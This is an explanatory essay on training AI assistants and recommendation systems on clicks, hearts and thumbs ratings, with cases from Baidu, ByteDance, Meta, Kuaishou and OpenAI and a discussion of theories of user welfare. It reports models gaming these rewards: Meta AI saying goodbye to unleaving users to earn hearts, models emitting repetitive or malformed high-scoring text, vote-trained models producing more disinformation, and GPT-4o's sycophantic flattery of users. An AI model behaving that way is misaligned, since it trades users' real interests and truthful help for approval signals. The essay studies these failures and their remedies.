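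A target can fail to serve its purpose for several reasons, which need different fixes. In these systems, random noise in the signal, misleading features of the text, and a change in the kind of text the model writes all contributed.

### Noise in single clicks

A user may ignore a good question because the answer was already enough, or tap a poor one by accident. Min and colleagues compared several ways of training Baidu's assistant to suggest three questions after an answer. Their results for four of them were as follows:

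| Training signal | Change in CTR | Relevance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | – | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| Raw clicks (DPO) | −1.4% | 80.9 | 83.9 |
| Predicted CTR (DPO) | +60.2% | 91.2 | 65.7 |
| Predicted CTR and diversity | +70.4% | 94.6 | 86.0 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether these changes in CTR come from live users or from the click predictor. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the suggestions for relevance and diversity. A suggestion gets full marks for diversity if it differs from the user's question, from what the answer has already covered and from the other suggestions.

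Training on raw clicks did slightly worse than not using clicks at all. In *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025), an earlier paper about the same assistant, Min, Huang and colleagues put the starting model's CTR on this task at about 12%, so roughly seven lists in eight drew no click. A method that treats every ignored list as a bad one therefore learns mostly from chance. A predictor fitted to a large log averages out much of that chance variation. Min and colleagues also tested a search box with a single suggestion, where training on raw clicks raised the estimated CTR by about 7%. They think raw clicks helped there because a single suggestion leaves less room for noise.

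More data reduces noise in measured CTR, but choosing the text with the highest score can bring some of it back. Suppose 100 wordings all have a true CTR of 1% and the company has shown each of them 1,000 times. Each should get about 10 clicks, but the luckiest will probably get around 18, which looks like a CTR of 1.8%. If the company picks that wording and uses it more widely, its CTR will fall to about 1%. Training a model against a reward searches through far more than 100 texts, so it is especially likely to settle on texts whose scores are too high by chance.

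### Features that go with clicks

A spurious feature is a property of the text that correlates with clicks in the logs but doesn't make the text useful. Unlike noise, it doesn't average out with more data.

The aggressive version of Meta AI, for example, learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. When a user typed gibberish, the model wished them well and said "bye", then did so again on the next turn. "Bye, sending love!" was typical of the phrases it overused. Han and colleagues found no such repetition in the moderate version and treat a lower weight on hearts as a practical remedy. The remedy is only partial, because "bye" was still almost three times as common as in the baseline, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as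 many follow-up questions. They leave a full solution open but suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a model can't trade helpfulness for hearts.

At Baidu, training on predicted CTR alone produced lists of similar questions. High-CTR questions share patterns, and a model that copies those patterns three times can produce nearly the same question three times. This is why the diversity score fell from 85.6 to 65.7. In a second task, where the assistant offers about eight short options for changing a piece of writing, the score fell from 81.4 to 59.4. The earlier Baidu paper reports the same overlap and adds that the reward model scored longer questions higher, so suggestions could get longer with each round of training.

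Min and colleagues at Baidu fixed both faults. They used a larger language model to remove near-duplicates before training. To control length, they chose preferred and rejected lists that were about equally long, so that the model would not learn to associate length with success. In the later paper, they added a diversity objective. They paired lists with similar predicted CTRs but very different diversity scores, and trained the model to prefer the more varied one. A weight of 0.1 restored diversity to 86.0, while a weight of 0.001 had almost no effect.

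Adding the diversity objective did not reduce clicks. The full system gained 70% on the first task, compared with 60% for predicted CTR alone. It also included other improvements, but removing only the diversity objective lowered the CTR slightly. A simple explanation is that someone who doesn't want the first question won't want two more versions of it, whereas a varied list gives them something else to choose.

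Yin and colleagues examined ByteDance's reward model and found that small changes of wording had large effects on its scores. After a request for ten questions about computers, the suggestion "Make it more specific to a particular type of computer" scored 3.34, while "Can you focus on a particular type of computer?" scored 0.14, although a user would get much the same result from either. "Make it more engaging" scored above zero after that request, and also after requests for a definition of honesty for first-graders and for an oath in Tagalog. They point out that these scoring patterns reflect what users often click. But a model could score well by offering the same few all-purpose suggestions to everybody.

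ByteDance responded by combining the click-based reward with others. Simple rules check that there are three suggestions, that they are short and in the user's language, and that they don't overlap. Other language models score their quality. Yin and colleagues counted the useful suggestions in 100 test conversations. A language model rated the suggestions first, and six people reviewed its ratings. The full system produced 80 more useful suggestions than the original assistant. Without the reward for diversity, it produced 62 more than the original.

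### Texts the predictor has never seen

A reward model learns from texts that the old system wrote, so its scores become less reliable as training changes what the language model writes. Yin and colleagues measured this problem, called distribution shift. Their reward model picked the suggestion that users preferred 67.7% of the time when the suggestions came from the existing model, but only 59.0% of the time when they came from a retrained one. Guessing would be right half the time, so the reward model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Its accuracy had held steady over the previous four weeks, so the passage of time did not cause the drop.

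Baidu's live tests showed that the click predictor had overestimated the gains from the best model in Min and colleagues' earlier paper. The predicted increases in CTR were 120%, 56% and 78% on three tasks. Over seven days with real users, the average increases were 63%, 24% and 42%, which are large but only about half of those predicted. For a model that stayed close to the original, predicted and actual gains were similar. Min and colleagues conclude that a predictor trained on the old model's logs is unreliable for texts with very high CTRs. Selecting scores that were high by luck, as in the example of the 100 wordings, may have added to the error.

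In their later paper, Min and colleagues retrained the predictor between rounds. They had no new clicks, so they gave more weight to old examples that the updated model would be likely to write. Over several rounds, the gain in CTR on the first task grew from 63% to 70.5%, but it reached only 64% with a fixed predictor.

Meta had the same problem when training AdLlama. After a certain number of training steps, the reward kept rising but the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose a version of the model saved before the decline. To find it, they used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human ratings. The two reward models would share some errors because both learned from Facebook clicks, but their random errors would differ.

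ByteDance relies on a penalty for text that its original model was unlikely to write. Without it, the model sometimes produced useless, malformed strings that earned a high reward, and the advantage in useful suggestions fell from 80 to 40. Yin and colleagues also built a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, which they subtracted from the reward. In live tests, this version raised CTR by 34.0%, compared with 31.2% for a standard reward model. Training the model to imitate good suggestions, based on past clicks, had already raised CTR by 24.7%. Most of the gain therefore came before reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model can learn to exploit a reward.

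### When people really do click

Predicting clicks more accurately doesn't help if the text that people click is misleading. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, faced this problem with the notifications that invite people back to its app. In *PushGen*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe that a celebrity's name or a specific number often makes people much more likely to click. This preference is real, so an accurate reward model will learn it. A model trained to maximise the reward may then add a name or number that the video doesn't support. Bie and colleagues tried reinforcement learning and DPO but decided not to deploy them, because false statements are unacceptable in a notification. They don't report how often such statements occurred, so readers can't estimate the size of the risk from the paper.

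Their system makes more limited use of click predictions. One model writes several notifications in different styles from a description of the video, and a reward model chooses among them. The reward model may still favour a text with a famous name, but because it only chooses among finished texts, it can't train the writing model to invent one. Bie and colleagues also filtered the writing model's training examples. They kept a notification only if it had a good CTR and led to a video that more than half of viewers watched for a long time and fewer than 40% left quickly. This removes much of the clickbait, since people tend to leave when a video isn't what they were promised. Where the system replaced a notification, clicks rose by 14%.

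*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) measured false statements. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for politicians and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two competing texts. El and Zou trained each model on the texts that won the most votes, then used GPT-4o to look for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harmful content. They had told the models to stay truthful, so their setup differs from that of an assistant instructed to promote a sponsor.

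The trained models produced more harmful content than the untrained models in 18 of 20 comparisons. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts while the trained model won 57.5% of its contests against the untrained one. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although that model also became more popular. Many of the other changes were small in absolute terms. For example, misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6% under one of the two training methods. The abstract pairs a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the paper's tables show that the two figures come from different training methods.

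El and Zou also asked real people to choose between sales texts, and they preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The simulated audience was therefore a reasonable guide to what people find persuasive, at least for sales. The experiment is weaker evidence about deployed systems, which often have other rewards and checks. But the audience judged each text without seeing the product, as people do when they decide whether to click on an ad, so in both settings a false claim can win before anyone can test it.

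The best-known failure of this kind in a deployed assistant involved approval ratings. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably increased the sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but this case doesn't show what effect the ratings would have had alone.

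OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop the update. The automated evaluations and an A/B test with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users seemed to like the update. The A/B test relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to please people would do well on these measures, so the test was unlikely to expose a model that pleased them too much. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces a statement in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A rating of one response records how the user feels at that moment, which may differ from how satisfied they are a month later.

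OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt, then restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours. For later releases, it said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' opinions. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

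## When a click does and does not show a satisfied user

Meta, Baidu and ByteDance all got more clicks by training on clicks, but that is good news for users only if the people who click are usually satisfied. Here, a user is satisfied if they judge the experience or its result to be good, though they can still end up worse off. There are four cases, because a user may or may not click and may or may not be satisfied. The table gives an example of each for someone who asks an assistant which boots suit a wet hike and sees a shop's ad below the answer.

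| | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | The shop has a suitable pair at the price in the ad | The shop sells only fashion boots, and the user returns to the chat |
| Did not click | The answer explains what to look for, and the user finds that an old pair will do | The answer is vague and the ad is irrelevant, so the user gives up |

CTR measures how often users click, but not whether they are satisfied. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) counted all four combinations of click and success at Microsoft, whose search engine now answers many questions on the results page. Trained judges watched recordings of search sessions and decided whether each query had succeeded. They judged 93.5% of the 5,009 queries with a click successful, and 53.2% of the 1,895 without one. Treating every click as a success and every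 missing click as a failure would have misclassified 1,333 queries, or 19%. Three-quarters of those errors would have been queries that succeeded without a click.

The sample was deliberately weighted toward difficult sessions, and the judges inferred success from what they saw instead of asking the users. The 93.5% figure also comes from search, where people often visit just to open a result. It would probably be lower for ads below a finished answer.

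### Why a complete answer draws no click

Search researchers call a query abandoned when the user neither clicks nor searches again. They long took this as a sign of failure. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) gave the name "good abandonment" to cases where the results page itself had met the user's need. They sampled 3,600 abandoned queries from Google's logs in the United States, Japan and China, and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. The share judged at least possibly answerable in this way ranged from 19% on computers in Japan to 55% on phones in the United States. These figures are upper bounds, because the real results page often fell short of the ideal.

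Someone who searched for "1 USD in GBP" needed only a number. But Li and colleagues ruled out good abandonment for "how to ace an amazon phone interview", because the answer needed more detail than the extracts on a results page could reasonably hold. An assistant can write that advice in full. Its users still need to click mostly for things outside the conversation, such as a download, a purchase or a particular website. After a complete answer to anything else, they have no reason to click, so a satisfied user normally won't.

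Click rates on Google fit this account. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and in 8% of visits to pages with one. They very rarely clicked on the sources that the overview cited. However, the data are observational, and Google may show overviews mainly for questions that need fewer clicks anyway. The study also didn't measure satisfaction, so some people who didn't click may have given up or accepted a wrong answer. Others may have stopped for reasons unrelated to the results, since *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) found that one in five abandoned searches had nothing to do with satisfaction.

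Good abandonment matters most when a company compares two versions of a product. In one of Microsoft's experiments, a new ranking model improved the click measures but reduced the predicted rate of good abandonment, and a measure that combined the two showed no significant change. In another, a click measure got worse while good abandonment improved. Based on clicks alone, Microsoft would have had reason to launch the first change and reject the second, but it decided to investigate both further. A company that judged an assistant's answers by the clicks below them would have a reason to prefer answers that left something out.

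### What else makes people click

A link's position affects clicks partly because people trust whoever chose the order. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eyes as they searched with Google. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked far more on the first. To check whether this was only because Google had put the better result first, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students. In 36 of the swapped lists, judges considered the second result more relevant, but students still clicked only on the first in 10 of them and only on the second in 7.

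The numbers are small, but the students seem to have trusted Google's ranking over their own comparison. Trust may matter even more when an assistant has just recommended the product.

The quality of the alternatives also affects clicks. When the researchers reversed the whole list of results, students clicked less often (0.64 times per query instead of 0.80), and the results they clicked were less relevant. A click therefore shows at most that an item looked better than the items around it. If an assistant suggests three poor follow-up questions, users may still click the least poor one.

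Users also have to decide whether to click a link before they can see the page behind it. As *The Anatomy of Relevance* (2015) explains, the chance of a click depends on how relevant the extract makes a page seem, which can differ noticeably from how relevant it is. Withholding information can widen that gap. People with $80 to spend can see from an ad for "Leather boots from $140" that it isn't worth clicking. "The mistake most hikers make with boots" gives nobody a reason to skip it, and some people will click only to find out what the mistake is.

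*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. Removing the measures against clickbait and "ad farms" had the largest effect. The change would have looked like a success after a month, when these users were more active than others by most metrics, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, they were less active.

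Accidental taps count as clicks but don't indicate interest, and they matter more when the CTR is low. If one impression in 1,000 led to an accidental tap, these taps would make up a fifth of the clicks on an ad with a CTR of 0.5%, but a sixtieth of those on a search ad with a CTR of 6%.

### Two wordings of one ad

Suppose a boot shop tests two wordings of an ad in an assistant, showing each one 10,000 times. Wording X gives the product and price, and wording Y hints at a secret.

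| | Clicks | CTR | Satisfied | Disappointed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording X | 80 | 0.8% | 60 | 20 |
| Wording Y | 120 | 1.2% | 66 | 54 |

Y raises the CTR by half, so at $3 a click, the company that runs the assistant earns $360 instead of $240. But only 6 of the 40 extra clicks lead to a satisfied user, and the other 34 lead to a disappointed one.

Whether Y is better for users depends on how bad a disappointing click is. Let a satisfying click be worth 1 and a disappointing click cost c. X is then worth 60 − 20c to users, and Y is worth 66 − 54c. Y is worse if

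66 − 54c < 60 − 20c

which is true when c is more than 6 ÷ 34, or about 0.18. If a satisfying click saves someone five minutes, Y is worse once a disappointing click wastes more than 53 seconds. At a full minute per disappointment, X saves users 280 minutes in total and Y saves 276.

This calculation leaves out the 9,880 people who saw Y and didn't click. Suppose X bothered no one, but Y annoyed each of these people a thousandth as much as a satisfying click benefits a user. The total harm would equal the benefit of almost 10 satisfying clicks, which is more than the 6 extra ones. Very small effects on people who don't click can therefore determine whether X or Y is better for users, and click data don't record these effects.

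The company would also notice the rise in CTR long before the drop in satisfaction. With 10,000 impressions for each wording, it can be confident that Y has the higher CTR. It would need about 90 survey answers for each wording to reliably distinguish a satisfaction rate of 75% from one of 55%. If one clicker in ten answers the survey, getting those answers for X would take more than 110,000 impressions.

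### Time on the page and surveys

Search companies have long tried to separate good clicks from bad ones by timing the visit that follows. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) defines a satisfied click as one after which the user stays on the page for at least a set time, and the satisfied CTR counts only those clicks.

Even if this measure identified every satisfied user correctly, it would favour the wrong wording in the example whenever c is above 0.18. Y has a higher satisfied CTR than X (0.66% against 0.60%), but only because the measure counts a disappointing click the same as no click. A company could correct this by subtracting something for each short visit, but it would have to decide how much.

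Time on the page is also ambiguous. A short visit may mean that the user found the price at once, and a long one may mean that the page was confusing. In ordinary search, more than 30 seconds on a page counts as a good sign. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) discusses why this is less clear after an AI overview. The long visit may be evidence against the overview, because the page supplied something it left out, or evidence for it, because it interested the user enough to read more.

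Wang and colleagues trained a language model to consider the question, the overview and the user's actions together, interpreting each action before predicting how the user would rate the overview. It predicted users' ratings better than the existing methods they tested. Hwang and colleagues' model combines time on the page, scrolling, and rewordings of the query that suggest the user is struggling. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 0.75, compared with 0.50 for guessing. For queries without a click it was lower, at 0.68, but an earlier rule had scored only 0.45.

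Paid raters can judge the page itself. *DynamicEmbedding* (2020) reproduces instructions for rating the pages behind search ads. Under these instructions, raters can't give a page a positive rating if the user wanted information that was already available on the results page. That standard would be hard to meet in an assistant, since the answer above the ad may already contain most of what the advertiser's page explains. A page that lets the user do something, such as check a size or make a purchase, would be more likely to meet it.

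Some of these corrections have worked well in practice. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, clicks fell in the short term, but more users kept coming back in the long term. This suggests many of the lost clicks had been worth little to the people who made them, although coming back is also a behaviour rather than a statement of satisfaction.

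Companies can also survey users about individual items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper already did this. A platform can survey a random sample of users, so that the most active ones don't dominate the results as they do in click logs. Answers are scarce, however, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which means the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation in answers. They are of little use for judging a single item, but may still help when a company averages millions of them.

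### What people engage with and what they say they want

The scarcity of surveys would not matter much if clicks and survey answers usually agreed. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how far engagement and stated preference agree on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each user, the first 10 tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, chosen largely by predicted engagement, and the 10 most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said of each tweet whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

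Readers rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much ratings typically vary), but they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Tweets chosen by the algorithm also made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that looked only at usage would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what users wanted, at least on politics.

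Stated preferences have problems too. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what each person said they wanted, which reduced anger and hostility. But hostility fell mostly because people saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

A later study suggests that the type of engagement matters. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in posts on X (formerly Twitter). The accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted tended not to (−0.15). People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched much less well, probably because people often reply to object. Clicks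 may be similarly mixed, since someone may open a link because they doubt the assistant's answer.

These studies are only indirect evidence about assistants. Milli and colleagues excluded ads, and Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and retweets. They observed each person's timeline at one point in time, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Someone scrolling through a feed also hasn't asked for anything in particular, while someone who asks an assistant about boots has stated a need and is less likely to click on something just because it is provocative. The Twitter results are probably most relevant to notifications and suggested questions, which also reach people who didn't ask for them, and much less relevant to an ad that matches the user's request.

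### The case for trusting clicks

Comparing the items a user clicked with those they skipped can remove some of these distortions. When students in the Google study skipped one result and clicked on another below it, judges agreed 81% of the time that the clicked result was more relevant, close to the 89.5% rate at which two judges agreed with each other. Joachims and colleagues conclude that clicks are unreliable as absolute ratings but reasonably accurate as comparisons. ByteDance relies on the same kind of comparison when it learns from suggestions that users skipped. The method is hard to apply to an ad that appears alone below an answer, because there is no other ad to compare it with.

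People can also learn something new from ads. Nair (2016) describes a field experiment in which search ads for restaurants helped people find what they were looking for. One explanation is that a new restaurant's willingness to pay for ads is itself a sign of quality, since a bad restaurant would not get enough repeat customers to recover the cost. Nair adds that the ads were useful and not merely disruptive because they were relevant to the search.

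A much larger experiment, on 3.3 million users of an American search engine, also suggests that ads can be useful to users. The search engine made ads less prominent for a random group, who then used it less than the group with the normal number of ads. The difference was larger among people who also used a rival search engine, and it lasted after the experiment ended. Less prominent ads also reduced traffic to the newest websites by about 10%, which suggests that the ads had drawn attention to businesses that the ordinary results missed.

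This is probably the best evidence that search ads can benefit users, but it covers only a particular number of ads on one search engine. The outcome was also usage, so it doesn't show directly that anyone was more satisfied. An ad has less to add when an assistant has already compared several products, unless the ad is for a new business or an offer the assistant doesn't know about.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether clicks and preferences agree for ads in generated answers. The study used 258 conversations, each with an answer and a matching ad, and placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared the versions two at a time on six questions, including which they preferred overall and which ad they would be more likely to click if they had to click one. They did this once with the ads labelled as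 sponsored and once without labels, producing 18,576 judgements.

The researchers turned these judgements into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so an average position scores 0.25. Without labels, people most preferred the ad late in the answer, which scored 0.352 for preference but only 0.199 for clicks. An ad after the answer scored 0.281 for preference and 0.325 for clicks. Leaving ties aside, the scores imply that about 56% of people would prefer the late ad to the one after the answer, but 62% would be more likely to click on the one after the answer.

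When the ads were labelled, preference and clicks no longer conflicted, and the position after the answer ranked first on both, with 0.364 for preference and 0.369 for clicks. ChatGPT puts its labelled ads in this position, so the result supports the view that a company can disclose an ad, place it where users prefer it and still get clicks.

Ai and colleagues' results don't show that users like having the ad. Every version contained one, so people could only choose the least bad position, and in Xu and colleagues' survey most people considered ads in assistants' responses unacceptable. The clicks were also hypothetical. Somebody who would never click on an ad still had to name one or call it a tie, and nobody had weeks to learn to ignore an ad placed after the answer. Finally, Ai and colleagues moved the same ad between positions, whereas an auction chooses between different ads, so their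 results don't show whether the ad with the higher CTR leaves more people satisfied.

Collecting human judgements on this scale is slow, and language models are not yet a good substitute. Ai and colleagues asked eight leading models to make the same comparisons. When the order of the two versions was swapped, the models gave inconsistent answers 31% of the time on average. Nearly all of them also preferred the ad after the answer whether or not it had a label, so they missed the effect of disclosure. Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* that AI judges also confuse fluent writing with writing that makes people want to click. They trained a smaller model on simulated readers, and it agreed with people in 86% of comparisons. It also scored 79% on a test of sensitivity to an ad's relevance, compared with 60–67%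 for leading AI judges. But they had no records of real clicks, so the model estimates only the intention to click. A company would still need to ask the people who did click whether they were glad they had.

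## Whether clicks show what is good for the user

A user can be satisfied with a click and still be worse off because of it. Someone who is behind on the rent may be glad to find a lender that pays out the same day, and may stay glad until the fees build up. Whether the click was good for that person depends on how it affects their welfare, meaning how well their life goes. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and their theories differ on which clicks are good for the user.

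### Four theories of welfare

Hedonism is the view that welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. For a hedonist, the borrower's click was good if it led to a better balance over their life than not clicking would have. That balance includes any relief tonight and any months of worry afterwards, but a record of the click doesn't show either.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to hedonism by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel. Many people would refuse to plug in, because they want to write the novel and not just feel as if they had. Desire theories allow for this, because they hold that people are better off when they get what they want. Clicks seem most informative on this view, since people usually click to get something. But desires conflict, and the borrower wants both cash today and a life without debt.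 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a version of the theory that gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. On that version, the click may have frustrated the borrower's more important desire, which was to live without debt.

According to informed-desire theories, what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. A click on a loan offer then counts for little if the user didn't understand the fees. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, a click matters only for what it leads to. If a user clicks a suggested question and learns something from the answer, the click has done some good even if the answer was dull.

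*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies the same theories to AI assistants. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that the goods they describe can support each other, since virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, which bring satisfaction and happiness. A hiker who finds the right boots at a fair price is better off under any of the four theories. The click itself is not a benefit under any of them, so a company that wants to use clicks to measure welfare needs to argue that the two are connected.

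### The argument from revealed preference

Economists have long used such an argument. Pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare, so economists began to treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices and value in money. Applied to clicks, the argument runs as follows:

1. A click is a free choice.
2. Free choices show what people prefer.
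3. People are better off when they get what they prefer.
4. So more clicks mean better-off users.

The argument is appealing because it treats users as the best judges of their own lives, so the company doesn't have to decide what is good for them. Each step is plausible when someone who needs boots sees an ad with an accurate price and clicks on it, but a company goes wrong if it applies the argument to every click.

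### Who chose the options

A user's choice to click is free in the sense that nobody forces it, but the user chooses among options that the company and its advertisers have selected and worded.

Suppose someone asks an assistant what to do about overdue rent, and two advertisers compete for the space below the answer. A lender bids $10 a click and has a predicted CTR of 2%. A charity that gives free advice to tenants can afford $0.50 a click and has a predicted CTR of 4%. If ads are ranked by bid times predicted CTR, the lender's ad is worth $0.20 per impression and the charity's is worth $0.02, so the lender wins. The charity would have to bid more than $5 a click to beat it, even though its predicted CTR is twice as high.

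As with search results, a click on the loan ad shows only how the ad compared with the alternatives on offer. It doesn't show that the user preferred the loan to free advice, because the ad for free advice never appeared. Clicks are therefore free choices only in a weak sense, though the user has better options if the assistant's answer mentions the charity anyway.

### Impulse and reflection

People also choose things that, on reflection, they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest emptied it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. The host means well but infers what the guest wants from what the guest does. In the paper's mathematical model, the company likewise cares only about its users' welfare but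 can observe only their behaviour.

Each user in the model has two sides. The impulsive side reacts to the item on the screen. The reflective side decides whether to visit at all and, whenever impulse doesn't take over, whether to continue. Only the reflective side's gains and losses count as the user's welfare. The model describes a feed of posts or videos, but an item could also be an answer that the user reaches by clicking on a suggested question. Four quantities determine what happens:

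- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side is still interested.
- *p* is the item's "moreishness", the probability that impulse carries the user straight on to the next item.

The reflective side stays interested for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. Impulse then keeps the user there for an average of p ÷ (1 − p) further items. The user gets nothing from these and loses W each time. On average, then,

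items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to an invented example in which W is 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreish | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 8 | 0 |
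| Drawn out | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Making the content interesting for longer raises the number of items viewed from four to five, and so does making it moreish. The two changes would look identical in an A/B test that counted items, although the first raises the user's net benefit from 4 to 5 and the second lowers it to 3. If the company keeps increasing moreishness, use grows until p reaches 0.8. Beyond that point the net benefit is negative, so users stop visiting and the number of items drops from eight to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of a platform suddenly delete their accounts.

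Their main result generalises the example. When the company can change only how moreish its content is, the version that maximises engagement gives the user a net benefit of zero. The same holds when moreish content is also somewhat more valuable, although a little moreishness can then be good for the user.

They also prove that, in this model, the most engaging content can differ from the content that is best for the user in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The drawn-out content in the table is an example of the second. An assistant could produce something similar by splitting one good answer into ten short ones, each with a suggested question that leads to the next. The user would not be clicking on impulse, since each click is worth their time when it leads to the rest of the answer.

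The number of suggestions matters too. In an extended version of the model, users choose among several previews, any of which may appeal to their impulsive side. If each suggested question has a 20% chance of doing so, there is a 49% chance that at least one in a list of three will. A longer list also gives the reflective side better options, so the best length for the user depends on the content. A company that sets the length to maximize engagement will often make the list longer than is best for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues found a case in which it would make the list too short.

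The model is simplified: it treats every item as a random draw from the same pool and assumes that users correctly predict how much they will gain from a visit. It proves that engagement can mislead even a well-meaning company, but it doesn't show how often this happens. That depends on the values of p, q and v in real products, which companies can't observe directly.

### Misinformed and manufactured wants

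Even a considered preference can be for something harmful. Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that false beliefs may lead people to prefer what is worse for them, and conclude that welfare is not the same as getting what one prefers.

Whether the loan ad helps a user can depend on whether they are right to expect that they'll repay on time. Suppose the lender offers $500 for two weeks at a fee of $75. A borrower who repays on time has paid $75 to keep their home, which may be a good bargain. A borrower who can't repay may renew the loan every two weeks for another $75. After 12 weeks they have paid $450 in fees and still owe the $500. Both borrowers clicked on the ad for the same reason, and both may have expected to repay on time, so the click log doesn't show which of them the loan helped.

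Someone can also choose badly without believing anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orphan who has trained in a monastery since early childhood. He is offered work outside as a cook or gardener, but chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what the alternatives would be like. A tenant who has never heard of a repayment plan is in a similar position, and an assistant could help by describing one. If the tenant then understands all the options and still wants the loan, an informed-desire theorist would accept that the loan may well be the best choice.

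More information helps less when the system has created the preference. Suppose someone with a serviceable pair of boots asks an assistant how to clean them. The answer ends with "Many keen hikers buy a new pair every spring", and an ad for boots appears below it. The user hadn't wanted new boots but now does. They click, buy a pair for $140 and like them. This would count as a success whether measured by clicks, conversions or a satisfaction survey.

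Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug shows why satisfying a desire may not benefit a person. The drug gives no pleasure, but every morning it creates a strong desire for another dose, and going without causes severe suffering. The drug is free and never runs out, so the addict can satisfy this desire every day for life. If welfare depended only on the number or strength of satisfied desires, taking up the drug would be an excellent decision, but most people think it would be a bad one. Creating a desire and then satisfying it is therefore not a benefit in itself.

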